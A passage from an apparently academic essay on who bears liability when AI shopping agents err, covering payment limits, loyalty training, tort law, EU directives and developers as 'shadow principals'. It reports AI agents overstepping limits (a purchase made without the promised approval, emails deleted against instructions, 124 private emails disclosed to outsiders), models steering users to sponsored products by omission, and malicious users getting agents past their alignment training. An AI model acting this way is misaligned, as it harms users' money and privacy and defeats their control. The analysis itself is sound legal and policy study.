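An application programming interface, or API, is a set of rules for how one program can send requests to another. A request in the right form gets a reply, and anything else gets an error. Desai and Riedl describe a shopper, Marla, who asks an AI agent called Orion for the best phonograph under $500:

1. Orion's developer has given the model a hidden text, the system prompt, that lists the APIs it can use and how to write each request.
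2. Orion searches for phonographs and sends requests to several shops' APIs, which return models, prices and ratings.
3. Orion recommends a phonograph at $399, and Marla agrees.
4. Orion sends the shop's purchase API the details it requires, including Marla's card number and proof that she has an account.
5. The shop's server asks the bank's API to charge the card, and the bank approves or declines.
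6. If the bank approves, the shop sends the phonograph and returns a confirmation number, which Orion passes on to Marla.

The shop and the bank run their own software, so Orion cannot get around their rules by arguing. As an added safeguard, Marla can ask her bank to alert her to any payment above $250.

In a second example, a historian named Marla asks a different agent to buy a rare book and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have pushed the price to $24 million, as happened on Amazon in 2011 with a book about flies. The agent tries to buy the book, but the card company declines the charge because it exceeds Marla's credit limit.

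Desai and Riedl add that nobody in this system profits from wild mistakes. A shop can refuse to serve a company's agents if they return too many purchases, so the company has a reason to reduce errors. This is a good argument about mistakes that shops and banks want to prevent, but a shop may be happy to sell someone more than they need.

### What the limits would catch in the mug order

Suppose the sourcing agent orders 5,000 mugs through the seller's API and pays with the shop owner's card. The limits here are invented:

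| Check | Who sets it | What happens to the $20,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| The order contains a valid product number, quantity and address | Seller | It passes, because 5,000 is a valid quantity |
| The seller has enough stock | Seller | It passes if the seller has 5,000 mugs |
| The card has a $25,000 credit limit | Bank | It passes |
| The bank sends an alert for payments above $2,500 | Owner | The owner gets a warning and can try to cancel |
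| The payment service rejects anything above $2,000 | Owner | The payment fails |

The seller's and the bank's checks let the order through, because the seller wants to sell 5,000 mugs and the bank expects the owner to pay. An ordinary credit limit would block the purchase of a $24 million book, but an $18,000 mistake can ruin a small shop without looking unusual to a bank. The API makes it possible to enforce the owner's limit, but somebody still has to set it. None of these checks would catch the commission, and neither would the delegation credentials.

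If the mugs arrive anyway, the owner can ask for a chargeback, in which the card company reverses the payment. Riedl and Desai, in their shorter 2025 paper, expect chargebacks to solve many cases in which an agent exceeds its authority. That may be optimistic, because under the US Truth in Lending Act, a credit card charge does not count as unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The seller could argue that the agent appeared to have authority because the owner had given it the card. A court would then have to decide whether agency law's rules on authority apply to software, a question Desai and Riedl hoped to avoid through engineering.

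### Training agents to refuse and to be loyal

Desai and Riedl rely on value-alignment training to stop an agent from writing defamatory posts, which payment limits cannot do. Before this training, a language model has only learned to predict the next word in text from books and the internet, so it may answer a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers collect people's ratings of the model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use its predictions to adjust the first. Some developers use ratings from an AI model instead. The usual goal is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless.

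Desai and Riedl call this training a strong and under-recognised barrier to harmful agents. They cite *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. Malicious users started all the malicious behaviour in the study. It often took them substantial effort and some failed, but they succeeded in many cases, so training makes abuse harder without preventing it. Someone determined to cause harm can also run a model without this training. Even with it, agents can cause harm that nobody asked for, as the blackmail simulations showed.

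Desai and Riedl think the three usual goals leave out loyalty. In one of their examples, an agent with a limit of $450 buys a phonograph for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent may have chosen the more expensive shop because it pays the agent's developer a commission, or because training led the agent to favor shops that oppose animal cruelty. In either case, the agent was helpful but not loyal to its user.

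The way a model prioritises instructions makes this worse. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec put the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. In one of its examples, a shop's assistant steers a customer away from a competitor's product, which is reasonable if the assistant openly works for the shop. But if a company sells a personal shopping agent and secretly tells it to favour certain sellers, the agent follows the company's instructions over the user's. Desai and Riedl say such an agent would, in the legal sense, be acting for the company.

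Riedl and Desai propose adding loyalty and disclosure to alignment training, with an exception where loyalty would break the law. A developer could test for loyalty by giving the agent thousands of choices between identical products and counting how often it picks the more expensive one. But if the company that deploys the agent can still override the user, even a model that passes this test may act disloyally under a different system prompt, so the test would have to include the instructions the company actually uses.

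### Explanations before and after an action

Training gives an agent general habits, but individual users want different things. Desai and Riedl therefore want agents to explain their plans before doing anything irreversible. In their example, someone asks an agent to get a document to another city by 9 a.m. and sets no price limit. The agent picks a courier that charges $150. If the agent first explained that it chose this courier because the task was urgent and had no price limit, the user could set one. An explanation afterwards helps the user decide whether to reverse the decision or give clearer instructions next time.

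If the shop's agent made the mistake in the mug order, its plan would list 5,000 mugs and the owner could correct it. This check would miss a mistake by the sourcing agent, as would an early approval, unless that agent also had to show the owner its plan.

Desai and Riedl warn that an explanation can create false confidence because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and they doubt that explanations should determine who is liable. An agent could truthfully say that it chose a seller because the mugs were in stock and within budget, without mentioning the commission.

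Agents do not always ask for approval when they should. OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025, was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action. It still bought eggs for $31 without consulting the user, a *Washington Post* reporter, who found out from a credit card notification. The bank's ordinary software alerted him after the agent's safeguard failed, which supports Desai and Riedl's confidence in payment systems more than their confidence in explanations.

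### Agents that use a browser like a person

Many agents can now move a mouse pointer, type and click through a website made for people, so they don't need a shop's purchase API. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw can get around some of the barriers they describe, because it can run any command a person could type into the computer. OpenClaw had two million weekly users before OpenAI bought it.

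They reply that these agents still have to log in and pay. The credit limit would stop the $24 million book either way. But an agent that uses the owner's account and card passes these checks as the owner would. The shop may not know that software is placing the order, in which case it cannot apply a lower limit to agents or ask a person to confirm. Agents also reportedly got past some barriers in the tests that led to the ICO's enquiries.

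Sellers can try to detect and block such agents. Desai and Riedl cite the March 2026 order against Perplexity as a sign that companies want to know when an agent is using their site, but the Ninth Circuit has since cancelled that order.

Sometimes an agent causes harm with access that the user deliberately gave it. A security researcher at Meta let OpenClaw work on her email, and it deleted messages despite her instructions. A login check could not have prevented this, because the agent had valid access to her account. Permission to archive messages but not delete them would have prevented the deletions, if the email service offered that option.

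Riedl and Desai identify other gaps in their 2025 paper. Some services do not check identity or payment, and an agent may make promises in a negotiation before it reaches an API that checks them. Bots already book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up and the restaurant never took a card number, it has nobody to charge. Requiring a card would help, but it would inconvenience honest customers.

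### Developers who profit from disloyalty

The market pressure that Desai and Riedl rely on to reduce errors is much weaker against disloyalty. When an agent orders the wrong goods, angry users, sellers and banks soon complain to the company that runs it. But the company may get no complaints if its agent pays $50 too much, and it earns a commission on the sale.

Desai and Riedl's own examples show how much money is involved. Daydream, an AI shopping service, receives a 20% commission on sales. Amazon has said it expects its assistant Rufus to add $10 billion to its sales in a year. Both companies earn more when people buy more, though this doesn't prove that their agents treat users badly. Desai and Riedl expect lawsuits and competition regulators to make large companies prove that they avoid conflicts of interest. That might work for Amazon, but a small developer could escape attention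 for years.

Riedl and Desai also suggest, citing two American cases, that good industry practice can protect companies from liability and reduce the need for strict regulation. YouTube built a system to find material that might infringe copyright, and Viacom's lawsuit covered only material from before the system existed. eBay spent about $20 million a year on safety work, including detecting counterfeits, which helped it defeat a claim from the jeweller Tiffany.

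These cases support good practice, but they do not show that it can replace legal pressure. Both companies faced wealthy opponents who could sue over existing legal rights. A user who overpays by $50 has no comparable power, and it is unclear whether an AI agent's developer owes that user a duty of loyalty. Developers have much less reason to adopt loyalty training voluntarily than YouTube had to look for infringing videos.

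### Harm that good engineering leaves

Even an honest developer's agent makes mistakes that pass every technical check. Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop in its office, where customers persuaded it to stock tungsten cubes and it sold goods at a loss. The agent was allowed to set prices and order stock, so the problem was its poor judgement about running a shop, which training a model to be harmless does not fix.

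Desai and Riedl want the companies behind agents to take responsibility, and they think product liability is likely to apply to some harms. But they note that software companies have often managed to disclaim liability. They also suggest a safe harbour for companies that can show through rigorous tests that they followed best practices.

Such a law would give developers a reason to test for loyalty, but a company can follow best practices and still cause serious harm. Suppose the shop's agent handles 4,999 of 5,000 test orders correctly, and the mug order is the kind of rare case it gets wrong. The developer might then owe nothing, and the owner would have to pay $18,000 for a mistake the owner had no part in. A fairer version would protect the developer from fines and punitive damages but still make it compensate the owner.

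### What Kolt can answer

Desai and Riedl argue that Noam Kolt's principles are too broad for engineers to use and neglect the third parties that deal with agents. They also say that his picture of alignment, in which an AI system serves one user, is out of date because developers already train models to avoid harming others.

Desai and Riedl criticize other scholars for treating software like a legal agent, but this criticism hardly applies to Kolt, who uses agency law only as an "analytic lens". They even cite him in support of their view that agency law's incentives and penalties do not suit software. Kolt calls agents "actors" while Desai and Riedl call them tools, but none of Kolt's three principles depends on that choice.

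Desai and Riedl's complaint about vagueness is fair for inclusivity but not for visibility, and they themselves recommend logs and disclosure. They accuse Kolt of saying both that monitoring is possible and that it is not, but he claims only that people cannot keep up with agents unaided and so need better tools.

The criticism is partly right about third parties. Kolt discusses outsiders whom agents harm, but Desai and Riedl are also concerned with a seller who needs to know whether a deal is binding and who will pay, and Kolt says little about this. The seller could learn from an identifier whom the agent represents, but not whether the owner must accept 5,000 mugs.

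The phonograph example shows a deeper disagreement. Desai and Riedl consider an agent disloyal if it pays $50 more to avoid a shop linked to animal cruelty, but the same choice could be an example of the inclusivity Kolt wants. Kolt does not say how much of a user's money an agent may spend on other people's values. Desai and Riedl's answer is clearer, and probably better for ordinary purchases, because users can ask for a cruelty-free shop if they want one. It works less well when the harm falls on people outside the deal and the user has no reason to care.

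Kolt's best reply follows from his article, though he does not make it there. Engineering and liability can work together, because a developer that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to build the checks Desai and Riedl recommend. Under Kolt's liability test, each new technical safeguard makes it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have prevented the harm. If a simple check of the total would have stopped the $20,000 order, engineers' ability to build that check is a reason to make the developer pay for leaving it out.

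## The objection that ordinary liability law is enough

A developer that left out a simple check on the total may already be negligent under existing law, in which case no new rule is needed to make it pay. Maarten Herbosch, who teaches law at KU Leuven, defends a version of this view in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025). He argues that tort law needs some targeted changes to deal with AI agents, but not a separate regime.

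Many scholars disagree, which Herbosch attributes to "technological exceptionalism", the belief that some technologies are so new that the law must change fundamentally. The internet caused the same dispute. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared a special law of cyberspace to a "law of the horse", which is unnecessary because the general rules on sales and injuries already cover buying a horse or being kicked by one. Herbosch accepts that exceptionalism helps to find weak points in the law, but he thinks it also leads scholars to exaggerate how unpredictable AI is, because they assume current systems have traits that only a hypothetical human-level AI would have.

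### What is different about AI

Herbosch uses economics to ask which rule would give each party a reason to prevent harm at a sensible cost. He compares a doctor who uses AI to read scans, a driver whose semi-autonomous car hits a cyclist, and a client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool. The client chose the tool and can be careful about relying on it, but the cyclist had no such choice, so making the cyclist bear the loss would not prevent accidents. Herbosch would let the cyclist claim against both the developer and the driver. He would also have users bear more of the liability the more they know about a system's limits, which gives developers a reason to explain those limits.

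Most of this applies equally to ordinary products such as lawnmowers. AI differs mainly in being complex and opaque, so users often cannot judge the risk, and in how widely its benefits can spread. For example, a self-driving car that causes fewer accidents helps cyclists who never pay the manufacturer. If the manufacturer had to pay for all the harm but could charge for only part of the benefit, it might build too few safe cars. Herbosch suggests compulsory insurance or public subsidies to spread some of the cost across society. This suggestion is hard to apply to a shopping agent, because its benefits go mostly to its user.

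Herbosch does not think current law is good enough. He would make developers liable for most harm even without proof of carelessness (strict liability), and he finds that American law usually does not go that far.

### Flawed training data as a manufacturing defect

In American law, a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as one cracked bottle in a million, however careful it was. If every bottle is too thin, the defect is in the design, and the injured person generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. An AI agent's mistakes usually look like design defects, because every copy runs on the same model. The injured person then needs experts to describe a better model, and the court has to decide whether the improvement would have been worth its cost.

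Herbosch suggests that a court could avoid this problem by defining the product narrowly, as the numbers inside the model that turn an input into an output. Training data would then resemble a material used in manufacturing, and flawed data would be like contaminated steel. The developer would be liable even if it had checked the data carefully.

Suppose the developer of the shop's agent trained it on old purchase orders. In some of them, the request was in boxes of ten and the order was in single mugs, so the agent learned that a request for 500 could mean an order for 5,000. The comparison with a cracked bottle fits here, because the developer meant to use accurate records and some were wrong. It fits less well for a model trained on much of the internet, since no developer has a specification that every web page must meet. Herbosch also notes that no established case law treats data this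 way and that AI makes mistakes for other reasons.

### When nobody can prove the cause

Courts require a victim to show that better training would more likely than not have prevented the mistake that harmed them. A victim may be unable to show this, because even a carefully trained agent makes some mistakes. Suppose an agent gets the quantity wrong in 3 orders out of 10,000. If proper training would have reduced this to 1, poor training accounts for two mistakes in three, and any victim can show that it probably caused theirs. If proper training would have reduced it only to 2, poor training accounts for one mistake in three, and every victim loses because none can show that it probably caused theirs.

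Medical malpractice law has faced this problem for decades. If a careless diagnosis cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 15%, the patient would probably not have recovered anyway. Some American courts still award compensation for the lost 25 percentage points, under a doctrine called loss of chance. If poor training accounted for one mistake in three, a similar rule would give the shop owner a third of the $18,000, or $6,000.

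Courts rarely use such rules outside medicine, and Herbosch suggests extending them to other harm from AI. These rules depend on error rates that the developer knows but the victim usually doesn't. His alternatives would help with this. Legislators could require the developer to disprove causation, or courts could treat keeping proper logs as part of reasonable care.

### Risky agents without intentions

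Some claims depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them harder to apply when software did the act. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose objective standards instead. Courts could presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does, and could also compare its behaviour with what would have been reasonable. If the behaviour was unreasonable, the people and companies that design, deploy or use the program would be liable.

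American law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind to protect human freedom. A journalist who falsely accuses a senator of a crime is liable only if they knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because a stricter rule would scare people away from political debate. Ayres and Balkin point out that software has no political liberty and cannot be scared into silence. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, they would ask whether its developer took reasonable care in choosing the training data, filtering the output and testing the model.

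The threat of liability can make developers too cautious. A company worried about lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse all questions about politicians, and users would lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that American law does not protect a lying speaker just because people want to listen. That doesn't fully answer the concern, because the law does protect a journalist's honest mistakes, partly for the sake of readers.

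Their more general rule is that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a person with software. An investment adviser who owes clients the highest standard of care still owes it when an AI agent picks the shares. This is a sensible minimum, but Herbosch would sometimes require more, because a doctor could be careless in using an outdated AI tool even if it still outperforms most doctors.

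However, Herbosch would slightly relax the standard for people who supervise AI through long, repetitive work, since nobody can stay alert indefinitely. A hospital could take advantage of this by replacing ten nurses with software and one tired supervisor. The two positions are compatible if the court excuses the supervisor but still asks whether the hospital was careless to rely on a single supervisor.

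Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to find something like intention in software. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies, and they list factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Their approach might distinguish an agent that keeps working around a blocked payment from one that misreads a number. They too would attribute an agent's conduct to people and companies without making it a legal person.

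### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

Under objective standards, developers still have a strong defence. Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and a developer can argue that nobody could have predicted the exact steps by which its agent caused an injury. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee has asked how a reasonable person could foresee what a system's builders could not.

Herbosch answers that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. The law professor Jonathan Cardi gives the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally careless because they took the same risk. Similarly, anyone can foresee that a shopping agent may buy the wrong thing.

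This answer relies partly on Herbosch's description of current AI as built for specific tasks. That description fits a program that reads scans, but not a general assistant that can use thousands of apps. Herbosch accepts that the answer may change as agents become more autonomous. However, each reported failure makes similar failures easier to foresee, which supports the answer.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Cecil Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes changing the law to stop developers from relying too early on the defence that harm was unforeseeable. Developers use complex neural networks because these are more accurate than simpler models that people can understand, and they let the agent choose its own steps. Abungu argues that these choices make the agent unpredictable, so developers should not escape liability because of that unpredictability.

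In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. American courts may consider foreseeability three times in such a case. A judge may consider it when deciding whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care. A jury may then consider it when deciding whether the developer was careless, and again when deciding whether the carelessness was closely enough connected to the death.

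States differ most on the judge's decision. Oregon courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable, whereas New York courts look closely at the facts. In New York the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular scheduling error, and might win before a jury heard the case. Abungu wants New York judges to ask only whether an autonomous agent injured someone through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. If one did, the case would go to the jury, which could still find that the developer had tested the agent properly.

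One objection is that unpredictability is built into the technology. Abungu replies that developers could have chosen more transparent models, such as decision trees, which reach a result through a series of simple questions. But no decision tree can plan a trip or negotiate with a supplier, so for many tasks developers must choose between an unpredictable agent and no agent. That may justify making them liable for whatever harm their agents cause, but it does not make the harm more foreseeable.

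The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object more generally to duties that ignore foreseeability, because nobody can take precautions against something they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that the jury would still consider foreseeability, and that developers could take general precautions even without knowing what will go wrong.

The counterargument is that Herbosch and Abungu expect too much of existing doctrine. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, AI makes errors so unusual that they leave a "foreseeability gap" in tort law. The paper proposes basing liability on why the system failed, which would require developers to keep track of how they built it. Rane (2026) agrees that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, because it often differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. But developers can foresee more of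 it by studying their systems carefully, and they currently have little incentive to do so.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. A harm described as "the agent made a mistake" is always foreseeable, but one described by every step the agent took almost never is. It is more useful to ask whether the risks the developer could foresee already justified a precaution that would have prevented the harm.

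The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would cost less than the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If one order in 100,000 causes an $18,000 loss, the expected loss is 18 cents per order. Checking an order's total against a spending limit costs far less than that, so a developer who leaves out the check is negligent, whether the mistake began with a misread email or a subagent's error.

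### Who would pay the extra $18,000

The owner loses money only if the purchase is binding. Under Ayres and Balkin's rule, someone who uses an AI agent to make a contract can't object that they did not know what the agent was doing. If the seller had reason to suspect a mistake, a court might let the owner cancel. Otherwise the owner owes $20,000 and has 4,500 spare mugs. Selling them for $1 each would reduce the loss to $13,500, but the loss in the table is based on selling none of them.

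| Claim | Who would pay | What the owner must prove | What blocks it in American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whichever company was careless | A duty of care, carelessness such as not checking the total, and that a check would have stopped the order | The loss is purely financial |
| Product liability | The maker of the defective agent | The agent is a product, it was defective when supplied, and the defect caused the order | The loss is purely financial, and a court may consider the agent a service |
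| Vicarious liability | The company for which the sourcing agent acted | The agent committed a legal wrong while acting for the company | Software cannot commit a legal wrong |

The negligence claim is likely to fail, even though the carelessness may be easy to prove. The company behind the sourcing agent has no contract with the owner and would probably owe the owner nothing. The developer of the shop's agent does have a contract with the owner, so a court would probably leave the owner to claim under that contract.

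One exception is negligent misrepresentation, the ground on which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot. If the shop's agent wrongly reported that it had ordered 500 mugs for $2,000, and the owner therefore missed the chance to cancel, the owner might recover something. The owner would have to show that the developer was careless about the accuracy of such reports and that relying on them was reasonable. A court might also reduce the award if the owner had kept a standing permission to spend in place despite warnings about the agent.

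Product liability also bars recovery for financial loss, and Herbosch notes that courts apply this rule consistently. Treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect would relieve the owner of proving carelessness, but the owner still could not recover such a loss. Herbosch lists this limit among the shortcomings of current law.

Herbosch considers vicarious liability misplaced for AI agents, for much the same reasons he rejects legal personhood. Ayres and Balkin use it only as an analogy. Even if a court treated the sourcing agent like an employee, the claim would probably fail, because a human buyer who carelessly caused the same financial loss might not have committed a tort either. If the shop's agent made the mistake, the analogy wouldn't help, because that agent was acting for the owner, who can't sue themselves.

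Suppose instead that a pallet of the unwanted mugs falls on a delivery driver and breaks her leg. The bar on claims for financial loss would not apply, and under Abungu's proposal the judge would accept that the developer owed her a duty. A jury might still decide that her injury is too remote from a mistake about quantities, and she would have a better claim against whoever stacked the pallet.

The shop owner's best remaining claim is for breach of contract, under terms that the developer wrote. In PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that contracts between businesses and AI vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators", but the owner is neither a consumer nor a regulator. The firm adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent, so the owner has some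 chance. Kolt's test, which considers who could have prevented the loss and who can afford it, would favour the owner more, but no court has to apply it.

### The European Union's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have changed how people prove negligence claims involving AI. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could often have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

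The revised Product Liability Directive is still in place and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to pass the necessary laws. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. An AI agent released earlier could still come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

The new directive makes clear that software is a product. It covers AI systems, whether they run on a user's device or in the cloud, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the person shows that it is likely. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. These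 rules deal with much of the difficulty that Herbosch finds in American law.

The EU's Product Liability Directive would help the neighbour whose flat flooded after three agents mismanaged a building's heating. If the flat were in the EU and a defect in one of the agents caused the flood, the neighbour could claim for the damage without finding out who had been careless. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so it would not cover the damage if the flat were used only as a dentist's surgery.

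The directive does not cover the mug order. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. Even someone who had bought the mugs for a wedding could not use the directive to recover the extra $18,000, though they might be able to return the mugs under consumer law.

National law, which varies by country, still applies to losses that the directive leaves out. French law has no general rule against recovering purely financial loss in negligence, while German law usually does not allow such recovery. A shop in Paris might therefore recover from the company behind the sourcing agent when a shop in Berlin could not. The withdrawn directive would not have removed this difference, because it would have left each country to decide which losses count.

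### How far refinements differ from rules for agents

Several scholars share Herbosch's confidence in ordinary law. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts designed tort rules to be flexible, and that treating AI systems as independent agents with no principal behind them is a fallacy. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to develop negligence law incrementally for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most AI agents run on. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote "Law-Following AI", so a scholar can favour both better negligence law and new duties for agents.

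Some of the proposed refinements are rules specific to AI. Abungu's category covers only autonomous agents, and only when the injured person sues an AI developer. Ayres and Balkin would make a developer liable for careless design where a human who made the same statement would be liable only for recklessness. Herbosch wants stricter liability than most makers of ordinary products face for their designs. These proposals would change who pays for harm about as much as interface's proposal would, which shifts liability to developers as agents become more autonomous. The main difference is that judges could adopt many of them without new legislation.

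Under ordinary liability law, judges can respond to actual failures, and a bad decision in one state does not bind courts in the others. But judges can act only when someone sues, and few shop owners would spend $50,000 on lawyers to recover $18,000. Liability can encourage developers to keep logs or enforce spending limits, but it can't make every company use the same identifiers. The objection is therefore much stronger against a separate tort regime or legal personhood than against rules that aim to prevent harm.

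Ordinary liability law is also weak on purely financial loss, which is what a shopping agent is most likely to cause. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1970, when it limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. Card companies had to absorb much of the rest, so they had a strong reason to detect fraud. A comparable law could make the developer of an AI agent pay for anything the agent spends above a limit the user has set. The user would have to prove only the limit and the amount spent.

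## The objection that agency law overlooks the developer

A law that made developers pay for overspending would not help with the commission in the mug order, because the agent can buy from the seller that pays its developer without exceeding any limit the owner set. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), the law professor Christina Lee argues that agency law lacks the tools to deal with the developer's role in such a purchase. Lee calls developers the "shadow principals" of their agents because they keep a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete" influence over software that appears to act for the user. The article is due out in the *UC Irvine Law Review* in 2027.

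*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) used the term shortly before Lee did, for a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers. Lee uses it for the companies that design, build and market agents.

### How a developer keeps steering an agent

The developer of an AI agent remains involved in every purchase the agent makes, whereas a recruitment firm that finds a shop an employee to buy its stock has little say in what that employee does afterwards. How the developer trained the agent may affect, for example, how many sellers it compares before choosing one. The user can't retrain the agent and may never discover these effects.

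The developer's hidden instructions, or system prompt, accompany each request, and the developer can change them at any time. An agent that treated all sellers alike on Monday might favour one on Tuesday, and the app would look the same to the owner.

The choice of tools is easier to overlook. If the developer connects the agent to only four mug sellers, the agent can't order from a fifth, even if the fifth is cheaper. The developer doesn't have to tell the agent to favour anyone, and the agent's log would show an honest comparison of the four.

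In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models handle conflicts between users' interests and a company's. Most models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when hidden instructions gently encouraged them to. Many did this without lying, by leaving out information or slanting their descriptions of the options.

Users can sometimes undo this influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) followed up the experiment and found that a user's short request for a table sharply reduced sponsored recommendations. The strongest request cut their rate by an average factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. This fits Lee's description of the developer's influence as incomplete. But the user has to think to ask for a table and read it before the agent buys anything, which defeats much of the purpose of a standing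 permission to spend. A table also can't include a seller the agent can't reach.

### Why the developer fits no existing role

According to The Regulatory Review, Lee finds that developers fall outside the categories of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for imposing some duties that would protect users and third parties. A court could try several roles for the developer of the shop's agent, but each fits only in part:

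| Possible role | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Second principal | The agent follows the developer's instructions | The owner never agreed to share the agent and can't see those instructions |
| The owner's agent | The developer offers to get things done for the owner | The owner has little control over how the developer runs the service |
| Third party | The developer has interests of its own | A third party deals with the agent from outside, while the developer shapes how it makes decisions |
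| Maker of a tool | The owner uses the developer's software | The maker of an ordinary tool has no influence over each use after the sale |

"Second principal" comes closest to describing the developer's role, but treating the developer as one could make the owner's position worse. A principal is normally entitled to an agent's loyalty, so if a court simply recognised the developer as a principal, the developer could argue that the agent owed it loyalty too.

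The problem is smaller when software openly works for someone other than its user. Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, carries Walmart's brand, so customers can guess whose interests it serves. They may still underestimate its influence. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* reports that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than those who did not. The figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, because people planning a large shop may be more likely to use it.

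### A duty of loyalty for the developer

Lee would keep agency law but adapt its existing duties, including loyalty, to account for shadow principals. Her article is still a work in progress, and legislators or judges could develop the idea in several ways. The simplest would be to make the developer owe the user a duty of loyalty in whatever part of the agent's behaviour the developer controls.

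Suppose the seller pays the developer a 5% commission, which is $100 on the 500 mugs the owner wanted and $1,000 on the 5,000 that arrived. Under an ordinary duty of loyalty, the developer would have to disclose the commission to the owner and get the owner's consent. If it didn't, the owner could claim the commission even if no other seller was cheaper. If another seller offered the same mugs at $3.50, the owner could also claim the extra $250 paid for the first 500.

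A duty of loyalty would help the owner less with the other 4,500 mugs. If the developer left out a check on order totals because it earned more from larger orders, the owner could argue that disloyalty caused the $18,000 loss. But if the agent merely misread a number, the owner would have to show carelessness.

The duty also has to leave room for instructions that protect other people. A developer should be able to stop its agent from helping a user commit fraud. "Never help with fraud" is easy to tell from "prefer sellers that pay us", but a developer that limits its agent to 40 sellers it has checked for honesty, and charges those sellers for the check, is harder to judge. A court could ask whether the restriction protects users, how much the developer earns from it, and whether users knew about it.

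Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, define the duty more specifically. They would require developers and deployers to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent and to avoid steering users in ways that materially harm their interests. Companies could use data from the agent's work only for the user's task, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

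These duties would apply only while an agent acts with the user's authority and within that task. This limit makes the proposal easier to accept, because a company would not become responsible for every interest of every customer. But Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, so the duties would not at first cover a shop owner buying mugs.

### Three obstacles to treating software as an agent

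Inyoung Cheong, Jiaxin Pei and five co-authors are more sceptical about applying agency law. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, identifies three obstacles, using other researchers' experiments as evidence.

#### One principal and one agent

Agency law assumes that each relationship has one principal and one agent, even when several relationships form a chain. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent's behaviour may depend on the company that trains the model, another that hosts it, the developer who builds an app around it, the suppliers of its tools, and the user. The user has no contract with most of the others. Lee's shadow principal may therefore be several companies, and the one that earns the commission may not be the one that trained the model to prioritize hidden instructions.

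An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, shows how the legal roles change with the setting. A traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a flight under $300 is at best a third party, because the software represents the airline. In another example, an invented literary agency, LitAI, uses AI agents to pitch a new author's book to publishers. The company would be the author's legal agent.

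LitAI's software is hard to classify as a subagent, because a subagent must be liable to the author and put the author's interests above LitAI's. Software has no money to pay damages, and it may follow LitAI's instructions over the author's. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible option is for LitAI to be the agent and take full responsibility for the software.

#### Duties that software cannot fulfil

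Cheong and colleagues examine four duties of human agents: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They argue that outsiders, as well as developers, can threaten an AI agent's loyalty. *Agents of Chaos*, the study of OpenClaw, reports that AI agents disclosed 124 emails after someone other than their owner described the request as urgent. The emails included bank account numbers and medical records. The agents disclosed them because they could not reliably tell whose instructions to follow, not because anyone had bribed them, as a third party might bribe a human agent.

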